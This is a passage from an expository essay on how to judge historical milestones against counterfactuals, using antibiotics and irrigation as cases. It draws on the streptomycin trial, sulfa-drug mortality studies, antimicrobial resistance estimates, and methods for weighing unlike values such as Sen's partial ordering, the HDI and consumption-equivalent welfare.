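We also have to decide which counterfactual we mean. In 1932 the German scientist Gerhard Domagk discovered that a red dye called Prontosil cured mice of streptococcal infections. Its active ingredient was sulfonamide, which the Austrian chemist Paul Gelmo had described in his 1908 doctoral dissertation. Without Domagk, someone else would probably have discovered its use a few years later, so his contribution may be those few years. To judge the drugs themselves, we compare the actual world with one in which nobody had them.

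Nobody can observe what would have happened without the drug, so researchers have to estimate it, usually by finding otherwise similar patients who went without the drug.

### The streptomycin trial

Occasionally, past cases are enough to show what would have happened without an invention. Penicillin had almost no effect on tuberculosis, but streptomycin, an antibiotic American researchers extracted from a soil microbe in 1943, looked promising. Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) began testing it in 1947. *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015), a history of tuberculosis treatment in Britain, describes how the MRC gave it to every child in a trial for tuberculous meningitis. The disease was almost always fatal, so doctors already knew what would happen to untreated patients. *Tuberculous Meningitis* (McKendrick, 1952) reported that 35 of the 77 patients admitted to a hospital near Bristol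 since 1948 were still alive. A few had arrived too recently for anyone to be sure they would survive, but without the drug nearly all 77 would have died.

Tuberculosis of the lungs was different, because some patients recovered without any drug. Kerantzas and Jacobs explain in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (2017) that this made the early results hard to interpret. A patient who got better after taking streptomycin might have recovered without it.

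So the MRC ran a separate trial with a control group. Crofton (2004), who coordinated the work at one of the hospitals, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. The patients were aged 15 to 30 and had severe, recent disease in both lungs. Each hospital had one series of numbered envelopes for men and another for women. Each envelope held a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control, in an order set by random numbers. Staff opened the next envelope only after accepting a patient, so no doctor could steer the healthier patients towards the drug. Both groups had bed rest, the standard treatment. The specialists who graded the X-rays did not know which group a patient was in.

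Britain was short of dollars and had bought only a small amount of the drug. Most patients would have gone without it anyway, so using a control group was less cruel than it might seem.

| | Streptomycin and bed rest | Bed rest alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 55 | 52 |
| Deaths in the first six months | 4 | 15 |
| Deaths in the next six months | 8 | 9 |
| Alive after a year | 43 | 28 |

These are Crofton's figures. Some accounts give 14 early deaths in the control group, which makes little difference. If the drug had no effect, a gap as wide as 4 deaths against 15 would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred.

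The control group shows roughly what would have happened to the streptomycin patients without the drug. Some of the patients on bed rest alone improved impressively, and without a control group doctors would have credited similar recoveries among the treated patients to streptomycin.

The results also showed the drug's main weakness. After six months, laboratories could still grow tuberculosis bacteria from 47 of the 55 treated patients. Many patients improved at first and then got worse, especially after the fourth month, as their bacteria became resistant to streptomycin. So the MRC tried combining it with a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that resistance developed in 70% of cases on streptomycin alone but in at most 9% on the combination. With further drugs and close supervision, Crofton's team in Edinburgh later achieved cure rates of 100% for tuberculosis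 of the lungs. A doctor who judged streptomycin by its first year would have seen a modest, fading benefit and missed how much the drug could do in combination.

### Sulfa drugs and American death rates

The trial measured what streptomycin did for one group of hospital patients. To judge the milestone, we need to know what antibiotics did for whole populations, including people who never saw a doctor.

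Penicillin's effect on national death rates is difficult to isolate because it came into use in the 1940s, at the same time as better blood transfusion, improved sulfa drugs and new pesticides against malaria. *Modern Medicine and the 20th Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2009) therefore studies the original sulfa drugs instead, which were the first drugs to work against a range of deadly bacterial infections. Some scientists would not call them antibiotics, because they reserve that word for substances that living organisms make.

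The arrival of sulfa drugs was a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances, not researchers, divided similar people into those exposed to a change and those not. It was useful for two reasons. First, the drugs spread quickly. Nobody could patent sulfonamide, a course of treatment cost less than $100 in 2009 money, and large-scale American production began in 1937. By 1941, between 10 and 15 million Americans a year were taking the drugs. Second, they worked against only some infections. A woman with puerperal fever, a bacterial infection after childbirth, had no effective drug in 1935 but had one in 1938, while someone with tuberculosis still had none.

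Jayachandran and colleagues first looked for the year when death rates started to fall faster. They tested every year from 1933 to 1942, rather than assuming it was 1937, and picked the one with the sharpest change in trend. For maternal deaths and scarlet fever, it was 1937. For pneumonia, it was 1938, when a sulfa drug that worked better against pneumonia became available. For tuberculosis, it was 1942, but that change was small enough to be chance.

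They then estimated the size of the effect by a method called difference-in-differences. For each disease, they extended the trend from before 1937 and measured how far the later death rate departed from it. They subtracted the same departure for tuberculosis:

effect of sulfa drugs = (departure from trend, treated disease) − (departure from trend, tuberculosis)

The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of anything else that changed around 1937 and affected both diseases, such as better food or the end of the Depression. The researchers used logarithms of the death rates so that they could compare proportional changes in a common disease and a rare one. For maternal deaths, one version of the calculation gave −0.28, or about a quarter fewer deaths. Before 1937, about 653 mothers died per 100,000 births, so sulfa drugs prevented about 163 of those deaths. The total fall was 292, so something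 else accounts for the rest.

The version they published in 2010, *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, gives slightly narrower ranges than the working paper. Between 1937 and 1943 sulfa drugs reduced maternal deaths by 24 to 36%, deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32% and deaths from scarlet fever by 52 to 65%. But they reduced deaths from all causes by only 2 to 3%. The working paper's lower estimates show why the overall effect was so small:

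| Cause of death | Share of all deaths before sulfa drugs | Estimated fall | Fall in all deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maternal causes | 1.1% | 24% | 0.3% |
| Pneumonia and influenza | 10.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Scarlet fever | 0.2% | 52% | 0.1% |
| All three | 11.8% | | 1.7% |

Most people were dying of something else, such as heart disease. The drugs more than halved deaths from scarlet fever, but so few people died of it that this hardly affected the total.

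According to the published version, sulfa drugs added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. American life expectancy rose by about 4.8 years between 1936 and 1943, so the drugs account for roughly 8 to 15% of the rise. That share may be a little low, because death rates were unusually high in 1936, which exaggerates the total rise. The estimate also leaves out other infections the drugs treated, including meningitis.

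White women benefited more than Black women. In 18 mostly southern states, maternal deaths fell by an estimated 26% for white women and 12% for Black women, according to the working paper's simpler model. The drugs were cheap, so price was probably not the main barrier. Jayachandran and colleagues point to segregated hospitals and worse medical care. Black mothers were still better off with sulfa drugs than without them, but the gap between them and white mothers widened.

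### What could be wrong with the estimates

The method makes the strong assumption that, apart from sulfa drugs, nothing affected the treated diseases after 1937 without affecting tuberculosis in the same way. One species of streptococcus causes both scarlet fever and most puerperal fever, so if it had become less dangerous in the late 1930s, both diseases would have killed fewer people even without a drug. Deaths from tuberculosis, which is caused by a different bacterium, would not have changed.

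The first major clinical trial of Prontosil, in 1936, has the same weakness. At Queen Charlotte's Hospital in England, 8% of 38 women treated for puerperal fever died, compared with 24% of the last 38 women who had not taken the drug. Such a comparison group, known as historical controls, can mislead if a disease becomes more or less severe over time, according to the course text *Randomized controlled trials*.

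Other evidence makes a milder streptococcus an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. Pneumonia deaths also began to fall faster in 1938, when sulfapyridine became available. Doctors used that drug mainly against pneumonia caused by a different species, the pneumococcus. Maternal deaths fell faster in large cities, where hospitals adopted new drugs first. A change in the streptococcus that causes scarlet fever would not obviously produce either pattern.

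The higher estimate for maternal deaths, a 36% fall, still looks suspicious. Puerperal fever caused about 40% of these deaths, and in clinical trials sulfa drugs reduced deaths from it by about 81%. Even if every patient in the country had received the drugs and done as well as those in the trials, maternal deaths would have fallen by only about 32%. Jayachandran and colleagues suggest that puerperal fever may have caused more than 40% of maternal deaths, since doctors found such deaths hard to classify. Better care in childbirth could also explain some of the difference. But in a separate study of American cities, Melissa Thomasson and Jaret Treber found that hospital births did not significantly reduce maternal deaths until sulfa drugs were available.

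The pneumonia estimate is also less certain because official statistics combined pneumonia with influenza, which sulfa drugs don't treat and which varies a lot from year to year. When the researchers left out 1935 to 1937, years with unusually high death rates, the estimate fell by about half. The drugs almost certainly reduced deaths from all three causes, but the exact percentages are less certain.

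### The McKeown debate

Thomas McKeown, a British professor of social medicine, argued in the 1970s that medical treatment had contributed little to the long fall in deaths from infectious disease. His main evidence was that most of the fall came before doctors had effective drugs. He gave most of the credit to better nutrition.

In 1977 John and Sonja McKinlay made a similar argument about the United States. They estimated that medical measures against the main infectious diseases explained perhaps 3.5% of the fall in the overall death rate since 1900.

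The argument from timing is sound within limits, but it can easily mislead. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year, better living conditions reduce this to 100, and a drug then reduces it to 10. The drug accounts for only 9% of the total fall, yet it prevents 90% of the deaths that would still have occurred. How important the drug seems depends on which figure we quote.

McKeown's own figures for tuberculosis in England and Wales show the same thing. In *The Role of Medicine* (1976) he estimated that streptomycin had reduced the number of deaths by 51% between 1948 and 1971, but by only 3.2% over the whole period since 1848. The second figure is so small mainly because it includes a century when nobody had the drug. It is useful for explaining the whole historical decline, but judging streptomycin requires the first figure, or something like it, because the counterfactual is the world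 after 1948 without the drug.

The sulfa study answers part of McKeown's challenge by showing that a drug could noticeably reduce national death rates even before penicillin. This is hard to reconcile with the view that medicine's role before 1950 was negligible. But Jayachandran and colleagues agree with McKeown that most of the gain in life expectancy in this period had other, probably non-medical causes.

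Their study cannot identify those causes, so it doesn't show that McKeown was right about nutrition, for example. *Why has under-5 mortality decreased at such different rates in different countries?* describes historical research on Europe that found little correlation between periods of economic growth and periods of falling mortality. According to a Cato Institute summary, recent reviews give more credit to public health measures, especially clean water. Their study also stops in 1943, so it doesn't measure the effect of penicillin or anything later, and "2 to 3% of deaths" is not the total contribution of antibiotics.

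The later drugs were very effective for individual patients. *The future of antibiotics* offers estimates, which it calls conservative, of how much antibiotics reduce the risk of death: 25 percentage points for pneumonia caught outside hospital, 60 for infections of the brain and its lining, and 75 for endocarditis, an infection of the heart. Of every 100 patients with endocarditis, 75 survive who would otherwise have died. These figures don't account for how many people caught each disease or received treatment, so they can't replace an estimate for a whole population. But they make it very unlikely that antibiotics made little difference after 1943.

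### Deaths from resistant bacteria

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so using them makes them less effective. The best global estimates of the harm come from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), a study in *The Lancet* that covers 204 countries and territories. It gives two figures for 2021, based on two counterfactuals:

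| What happens to resistant infections in the counterfactual | Deaths in 2021 | Forecast for 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs can treat them ("attributable" deaths) | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
| Nobody catches them ("associated" deaths) | 4.71 million | 8.22 million |

The smaller figure is the better measure of the deaths resistance itself causes, because the larger one, though often quoted, includes many patients who would have died even if the drugs had worked. IHME's *More than 39 million deaths from antibiotic-resistant infections* (2024), a press release from the American health-statistics institute behind the study, totals the forecast deaths to 2050.

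All these numbers depend heavily on modelling. Some of the data about which infections lead to death came from only 23 countries, and the researchers had to estimate the rest. The forecast for 2050 also assumes a likely path for medicine and population. About two-thirds of the attributable deaths in that forecast are among people aged 70 or over, which is why attributable deaths rise by about 70% between 2022 and 2050 while the healthy years of life lost (DALYs) rise by only 9%.

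The World Health Organization tracks how often laboratories find resistance, which doesn't show how many people die from it. In October 2025 it reported that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that it monitors. The one-in-six figure may overstate resistance among all infections, because doctors in many countries send samples to a laboratory only when a patient is very ill or the first drug has failed.

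### Could resistance reverse the verdict?

The million deaths a year from drug-resistant infections are not a strong reason to doubt that antibiotics were a step forward, because neither counterfactual in the *Lancet* study is a world without antibiotics. If a man dies today of a blood infection that no drug can treat, no drug could have treated him in that world either. His death shows that antibiotics have lost some of their benefit, not that their invention left him worse off.

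Some harms do count against antibiotics in a comparison with a world that never had them. Resistant bacteria may infect some people who would otherwise have had no infection. The drugs can also harm patients directly. In 1937 about 100 Americans died after taking an untested liquid sulfa preparation, and streptomycin often damaged the inner ear.

Deaths from antibiotic resistance are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits of antibiotics. Suppose, unrealistically, that antibiotics caused all 1.14 million deaths attributed to resistance in 2021. If treatment reduces the risk of dying of pneumonia by 25 percentage points, treating about 4.6 million pneumonia patients would save as many people. Matching the 1.91 million deaths forecast for 2050 would take about 7.6 million patients. Doctors almost certainly treat more cases of serious pneumonia than that every year, and pneumonia is only one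 of the infections that antibiotics cure.

The *Lancet* study also forecasts that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. That is more than twice the deaths it attributes to resistance over roughly the same period. Better access to antibiotics would not account for all of the prevented deaths, but the forecast suggests that many people still die because they can't get antibiotics that would work.

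Even if every antibiotic stopped working tomorrow, the people they had already saved would still have lived longer. Future patients would be roughly where patients were in 1930, with better hospitals and vaccines. They could be worse off than if antibiotics had never been invented only if the drugs had led people to neglect something better. This is possible, because before sulfa drugs researchers were developing treatments for infections from antibodies in animal blood, and they might have made more progress without an easier option. But nobody knows how good those treatments would have become, and at the time they were expensive and often made patients ill.

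So resistance reduces the benefit of antibiotics but probably doesn't turn it into a loss. Judging how people used the drugs is a separate question, which calls for a comparison with a world that had antibiotics and used them more carefully. The danger of resistance was clear early on. *The Silent Pandemic* reproduces records of penicillin-resistant staphylococci at Hammersmith Hospital in London from 1946 to 1948, and Corner and Mason (1951), in *Streptomycin*, warned that resistant strains were "a potential menace to the rest of the community". It is consistent to think that antibiotics were a great step forward and that decades of careless use were a serious mistake.

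### How far down the causal chain to count

Counting only deaths leaves out any effects on survivors' later lives. *The Long Run Effects of Early Life Pneumonia* (2011) finds that Americans born after sulfa drugs arrived had more schooling, higher incomes and less disability. The improvements were larger in states where pneumonia had killed more people before 1937, as we would expect if the drugs were responsible.

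These later benefits depended on more than the drugs. According to *The long run economic effects medical innovation and the role of opportunities* (2026), the gains in education and earnings among Black Americans were larger in states that discriminated less. Suppose a Black child survived because of sulfa drugs and finished high school because the state had a decent school that would admit her. She would not have graduated if either the drug or the school had been missing, so it makes no sense to give each a share of the credit and expect the shares to add up to 100%.

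The problem gets worse as the chain of causes gets longer. Karnofsky's table summarising human history lists the events he thinks did most for people's capabilities and well-being, and it hardly includes the Roman Empire or ancient Greece. A reader objected that both may have been necessary for later moral progress. Rome spread Christianity across Europe, and people often argue that its golden rule inspired opposition to slavery. Greek philosophy helped inspire the Enlightenment ideals that, in the reader's view, led to abolition.

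Karnofsky replied that including every earlier development that might have mattered would make the table unwieldy and fill it with judgement calls. He is also sceptical when someone credits an idea with a change that came centuries later. If the idea was around all that time and little happened, something else probably explains why the change came when it did.

The second reply is right about timing, but a long delay doesn't show that the earlier idea was unnecessary. Gelmo described sulfonamide in 1908, and it cured nobody for 27 years, until researchers in the 1930s discovered what it could do. His dissertation still mattered, because it was one reason nobody could patent the substance, which helped make the drugs cheap and quick to spread.

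Historians can document each step from Gelmo's dissertation to the drugs, but the route from Rome to abolition has many more steps, most of them disputed. If a chain has five steps and we are 80% confident of each, given the ones before it, we should be only about 33% confident of the whole chain. Anyone who gives Rome credit for Christian opposition to slavery should also count the many centuries in which most Christians accepted it.

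It is reasonable to follow a milestone's effects for as long as there is evidence of what would have happened without it, and to say where the count stops. Stopping doesn't mean the later effects were zero. In December 1936 the *New York Times* reported that Prontosil had cured President Franklin D. Roosevelt's son of a deadly infection. The son later served in Congress, but it would be odd to count his votes when judging sulfa drugs. If he had died, someone else would have held the seat, and we have no good way of knowing how that person would have voted.

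## Weighing gains against losses of different kinds

The benefits and harms of antibiotics were fairly easy to compare because both could be measured largely in deaths prevented or caused. Most milestones are harder to judge because their gains and losses have no common unit. A canal may bring a village more food but also more hours of digging. Someone who knows both amounts exactly still has to decide whether the village is better off.

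### When no weighing is needed

One state dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that counts and better in at least one. If the canal brought more food and changed nothing else that anyone cares about, the village with the canal would dominate the village without it. We would only have to decide that more food is better than less, not how much food matters.

The economist Amartya Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, gives these figures for 1984:

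| Country | Life expectancy (years) | National income per head (US$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sri Lanka | 70 | 360 |
| China | 69 | 310 |
| Mexico | 66 | 2,040 |
| Brazil | 64 | 1,720 |
| South Africa | 54 | 2,340 |

If only income and length of life count, Sri Lanka dominates China and Mexico dominates Brazil. In the other eight pairs, people in the richer country live shorter lives, so neither country dominates. On average, South Africans had more than six times the income of Sri Lankans but died 16 years earlier.

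To judge dominance, we need to know only which state is ahead in each respect, not by how much, so it doesn't matter whether we measure health in years of life or by a score that rises with them.

But dominance depends on what we count, and each item we add can end it. Sen reports that the Indian state of Kerala did better than any other state on length of life and education, so it dominated them all if only those two things count. It was also one of the poorest states, and its people seemed to be ill more often than people in some others, so it no longer dominates them all if we also count either income or illness.

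Nearly every milestone makes something worse for someone. Streptomycin damaged some patients' hearing, so even a world with antibiotics isn't better in every respect than one without them.

### An invented example

Suppose a change affects three things, each scored from 0 to 1. Length of life improves by 0.10, food improves by 0.15 and free time worsens by 0.20. To reach an overall verdict we need weights, which are numbers saying how much each kind of gain or loss counts. If the weights add up to 1, then:

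overall change = (weight of life × 0.10) + (weight of food × 0.15) − (weight of free time × 0.20)

| Weight of life | Weight of food | Weight of free time | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +0.017 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.038 |

With equal weights the change is a gain, but it is a loss if free time gets half the weight. If free time has weight w and life and food share the rest equally, the overall change is 0.125 × (1 − w) − 0.20 × w, which becomes negative once w exceeds about 0.38.

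The weight on free time at which the change turns from a gain into a loss also depends on how we divide the remaining weight between length of life and food. It is 0.33 if the rest all goes to length of life and 0.43 if it all goes to food. So the change is a gain for anyone who gives free time a weight below 0.33 and a loss for anyone who gives it more than 0.43, however they divide the rest.

The scores already reflect a decision about how much each thing matters. A loss of 0.20 means a fifth of the distance between the worst and best amounts of free time on the scale. If we made that scale twice as long, the same lost hours would count as 0.10, and the verdict would flip at a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.38. Two people can therefore both claim to use equal weights and reach opposite verdicts because they chose different end points.

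### Sen's partial ordering

Sen proposes that people can judge a change without agreeing on one set of weights, as long as they agree on which sets are admissible, meaning reasonable enough to take seriously. A change is better if it is better under every admissible set, worse if it is worse under every one, and unranked otherwise. This gives a *partial ordering*, a ranking that covers some pairs of alternatives and not others.

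Suppose people agree that each of the three weights in the example should be between 0.25 and 0.35. The set least favourable to the change gives 0.35 to free time, 0.35 to life and 0.30 to food. Even with these weights the overall result is +0.01, so the change counts as better. If people also allow weights up to 0.40, the least favourable set gives −0.0075. Equal weights still give a gain, so the change becomes unranked.

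If we allow every set of weights, we can rank one outcome above another only when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Narrowing the range of allowed weights lets us rank more outcomes, and allowing only one set lets us rank them all.

Sen first developed the idea for comparing one person's welfare with another's. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) analyses cases where such comparisons are partly possible, whereas economists had mostly assumed that they were either fully possible or impossible. Sen's Nobel lecture (Sen, 1999) gives the example of the emperor Nero and the burning of Rome. We can be sure that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained, even if we can't measure anyone's welfare precisely. More recently, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, apply the approach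 to cases such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

But someone has to decide which weights are admissible, and an enthusiast for the change could rule out any weight above 0.30 for free time and declare the matter settled. Sen accepts that narrowing the range takes moral argument and that scientific argument alone can't resolve every dispute about what matters in a life. He concludes that we should expect some alternatives to stay unranked.

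Milestones can also change what people value, which makes them harder to judge. Suppose the people who lived before the change in our example gave free time a weight of 0.5, while their grandchildren, who grew up with full granaries and long working days, give it 0.2. The change is a loss by the grandparents' values and a gain by the grandchildren's. Sen suggests calling such a change an improvement only if it is better by both the earlier and the later values. He defends this only as a practical rule, since values may change again. But the rule does keep us from calling a milestone an improvement merely because it led later generations to approve of it.

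### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, is probably the best-known attempt to combine different kinds of improvement into one number. It covers life expectancy, education and income per head. UNDP converts each into a score between 0 and 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum. For income it uses the logarithm, so an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one.

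Until 2010 the index was the ordinary average of the three scores:

HDI = (health + education + income) / 3

Since then it has been their geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

UNDP made the change because, in an ordinary average, a gain on one of the three scores offsets an equal loss on another, however low that other score already is. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63, slightly above a country that scores 0.60 on all three. Its geometric mean is only 0.43, far below the other country's 0.60.

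Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research department, objected to what this did to the value of a year of life. Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies an exchange rate between them:

implied value of a year of life = (rise in HDI from one more year of life expectancy) / (rise in HDI from one more dollar of income per head)

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the new HDI valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person per year and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore raise its HDI. The value of a year was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

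This happens because the new formula multiplies the three scores. Suppose a very poor country scores 0.40 for health and 0.01 for income. Raising the income score to 0.02 takes very little money, but it doubles the product, so the health score could fall by half, to 0.20, without changing the country's HDI. Under the old formula, the same extra income would have offset a fall in health of only 0.01. UNDP had wanted to stop countries from offsetting failure in one area with success in another, but in the poorest countries the new formula let a small rise in income offset a large fall in life expectancy.

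It also shows that the formula can give the three scores equal weight and still trade money against life at vastly different rates from country to country.

Francisco Rodríguez of UNDP defended the index by saying that these money values were irrelevant to it. Ravallion (2010) replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Ravallion is right, because an index implies trade-offs between its components whether or not its designers examined them.

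It is less clear what UNDP should have done instead. Ravallion proposed an alternative index, and Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that its trade-offs were more sensible than the HDI's but its country rankings were less sensible. People evidently have opinions about which countries should rank higher and about what a year of life is worth, and a simple formula may not match both sets of opinions.

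UNDP still uses the geometric mean, according to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*, and still judges the world's progress by the index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global HDI rose by just 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. A rise this small can mean that little changed or that a loss in one component cancelled a gain in another, so readers have to look at the components to find out which.

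### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Instead of choosing a formula and discovering its exchange rates later, we could start from the exchanges that people would accept. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, do this by asking how someone would choose between countries without knowing who they would be in either. To compare France with the United States, imagine a person who will live a whole life as a randomly chosen resident of one or the other. We reduce everyone's consumption in the United States until this person no longer minds which country they get. The fraction that remains, λ, is France's *consumption-equivalent welfare*:

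expected lifetime utility in the US, with consumption multiplied by λ = expected lifetime utility in France

Utility here is a number for how good a life is for the person who lives it. In a simplified version of the model, λ depends on four things:

ln λ = [(e_F − e_US) / e_US] × u_F + ln(c_F / c_US) + [v(l_F) − v(l_US)] − ½ × (σ_F² − σ_US²)

The terms stand for length of life, consumption, leisure and inequality, in that order. e is life expectancy, u_F is the utility of an average year in France, c is consumption per head, v(l) is the value of leisure and σ measures inequality in consumption. Inequality lowers the result because the imagined person might turn out to be poor, and consuming less than the average would reduce their utility more than consuming the same amount above it would increase it.

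These are the figures for 2005:

| | France | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP per head (US = 100) | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per head (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy (years) | 80 | 77 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality of consumption (σ) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare (US = 100) | 92 | 100 |

Neither France nor the United States is ahead on every measure. On consumption alone, France is at 60% of the American level, but its longer lives, extra leisure and lower inequality each add roughly 10 percentage points, which brings it to 92%. Jones and Klenow find that, across many countries, their measure is highly correlated with GDP per head but often differs a lot from it. Western Europe is closer to the United States on their measure than on GDP per head, while many developing countries are further behind.

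The weights come from evidence about choices, such as how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. That evidence is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it. Adding three years to a life of 77 makes it about 4% longer, which raises λ by about 17% if u_F is 4 but by only 8% if u_F is 2.

The method also relies on value judgements. It assumes everyone has the same preferences, so a French person who would happily work more for more money gets the same credit for leisure as one who wouldn't. It counts all time away from paid work as leisure, even for someone looking for a job. But anyone who disagrees with one of these assumptions can see where it enters and change it, which was much harder with the HDI.

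We can ask the same question about a milestone by comparing the world as it is with a world without it, instead of comparing two countries. For antibiotics, we would ask what share of their consumption someone would give up for life to avoid living in a world without antibiotics.

### Does a ranking survive other weights?

No set of weights is beyond dispute, so it helps to know how much a verdict depends on them. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) show in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that A's weighted average is at least as high as B's under every possible set of weights exactly when A is at least as good as B in every respect, a condition called dominance. If A is worse in even one respect, putting all the weight there puts B ahead.

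They also propose a measure for rankings that survive only some weights:

r = A / (A + B)

A is the leader's margin under the original weights. B is the largest margin by which the other side could win under any weights, or zero if it can never win. The result runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking holds under any weights. It is also the largest share of the total weight that we can move from the original set to any other set without reversing the ranking.

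In the invented example with equal weights, A is 0.017 and B, the loss if only free time counts, is 0.20, so r is about 0.08. The verdict is fragile because moving just 8% of the weight onto free time brings the change to its flipping point of 0.38.

Foster and colleagues applied the test to the 2004 HDI figures, using the old formula:

| Ranking | Margin | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia ahead of Sweden | 0.006 | 100% |
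| Iceland ahead of the United States | 0.012 | 27.9% |
| Ireland ahead of Canada | 0.006 | 14.3% |

A bigger margin doesn't make a ranking less sensitive to the weights. Australia was ahead of Sweden on health, education and income, so no weights could reverse their order. Ireland led Canada by the same margin but was behind on health. If we raise the weight of health from a third to about 43% and split the rest equally between education and income, Canada moves ahead.

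Among all 177 countries, 69.7% of pairs kept the same ranking whatever the weights, and about 92% had an r of at least 25%. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs kept the same ranking whatever the weights. The choice of weights therefore hardly matters when comparing Norway with Niger, but matters a lot when comparing it with Iceland.

I would not expect 70% of milestones to do as well. Long lives, schooling and income tend to go together, which makes dominance common in the HDI. Free time, wild land and independence don't obviously rise with them. People also argue most about milestones that did serious damage of some kind, and dominance can't show that those were steps forward.

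Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, adapt the test to cases where people agree on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component. They use it to check whether countries' HDI improvements over time hold for all weights within those limits. Judging a milestone is more like assessing these improvements than ranking countries, although comparing a country with its own past doesn't show what would have happened without the milestone.

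### Values that may have no common scale

All these methods put a number on how much each thing matters. Some philosophers doubt that this can be done for values as different as health and freedom. The International Panel on Social Progress, a large group of researchers, took a similar view in its report. In the chapter on values (*Social progress*), Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues (2017) list well-being, freedom, non-alienation, solidarity, esteem, cultural goods, environmental values and security. They argue that each matters for its own sake and allow for progress in one alongside decline in another.

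Outcomes are *incommensurable* if no numerical scale can measure their overall value, and *incomparable* if we can't even rank them. Incommensurable outcomes can still be comparable. For example, a medicine that saves a million children but causes one folk song to be forgotten makes the world better, even if no scale can measure the value of both the children's lives and the song.

Incomparability is harder to establish. Suppose a new road brings a village a clinic, which adds ten years to life expectancy, but the young people move away and the village's language dies out. Someone thinks about this carefully and judges neither state better. If the two were exactly equal, one extra week of life expectancy should make the road an improvement. Most people who found the original choice hard would find it just as hard with the extra week, so they evidently didn't think the two were equal. Joseph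 Raz and some other philosophers take such cases as evidence that the options are incomparable. Others reply that one state may well be better and we just don't know which.

For judging milestones, it may not matter whether the difficulty comes from incomparability or ignorance. If the admissible weights cover a wide range, the language outweighs both ten years of life and ten years and a week under some weights but not others. Sen's rule then leaves the change unranked with or without the extra week.

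Judging progress is harder for someone who thinks no weights can relate two values, because they can rely only on dominance, which counts a change as a gain if it improves at least one value and worsens none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who believes in long-term progress and thinks the parts of well-being are incommensurable has to show that these parts reinforce each other, or at least don't clash. The eighteenth-century French writers Turgot and Condorcet argued that scientific discovery and political freedom did reinforce each other. If they were right, nobody has to weigh one against the other. But a period in which science advanced and freedom declined could not be ranked.

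Richardson and colleagues also argue that some objections to a change are not about its results and so don't belong in the weighing. Reducing infant mortality is good, but that doesn't permit anyone to steal the money for the medicine. Someone can think that a milestone left people better off and also that the way people achieved it was wrong.

### What people with different weights can agree on

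We can't calculate how much free time is worth. But suppose life and food split the remaining weight equally. Two people who disagree about the worth of free time can then still agree, by checking the arithmetic, that the invented change is a gain if free time's weight is below about 0.38 and a loss if it is above. The range of weights under which a verdict holds therefore has agreement-based objectivity, even when the verdict itself doesn't. The range is objective only for a given list of effects and set of scales, so whoever reports it has to report those too.

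Streptomycin shows how useful such a range can be. In the British trial, 78% of patients on the drug were alive after a year, compared with 54% of those on bed rest alone. Suppose, unrealistically, that every survivor in the streptomycin group lost all hearing and nobody in the other group did. If deafness takes away a share d of a healthy year's value, the two groups' outcomes are equally good when 0.78 × (1 − d) = 0.54, or d is about 0.31.

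The international survey's weight for complete hearing loss, 0.033, may be too low, but streptomycin would still come out ahead if the weight were nine times higher. The break-even weight is 0.31. Someone who thinks deafness takes away half the value of life would calculate the same break-even weight but conclude, at least on these extreme assumptions, that streptomycin's losses outweighed its gains.

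## Irrigation: who gained, who lost and how many people there were

People who agree on what food, health and free time are worth can still disagree about an irrigation canal, because it may enrich one family and do nothing for its neighbours. It may also change how many people there are. Some of the best evidence on both effects comes from India, where more than 300,000 km of canals bring water to over 130,000 villages, nearly one in four.

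### Villages just above and just below a canal

Governments tend to build canals where the land is promising or the local politicians have influence, so comparing villages with and without canals can't show what the canals did. Asher, Campion and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Run Development Impacts of Agricultural Productivity Gains*, instead compared neighbouring villages a few metres above and below a canal. Water in these canals only flows downhill, so only the lower villages can use it on their fields, but both groups have much the same soil, rainfall and markets.

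The researchers took settlements within 10 km of a canal and within 50 metres of its height, and compared only those in the same subdistrict, an area of about 100 settlements. They left out places within 2.5 metres of the canal's height, since some of their fields might be above the canal and others below. In simplified form, they estimated:

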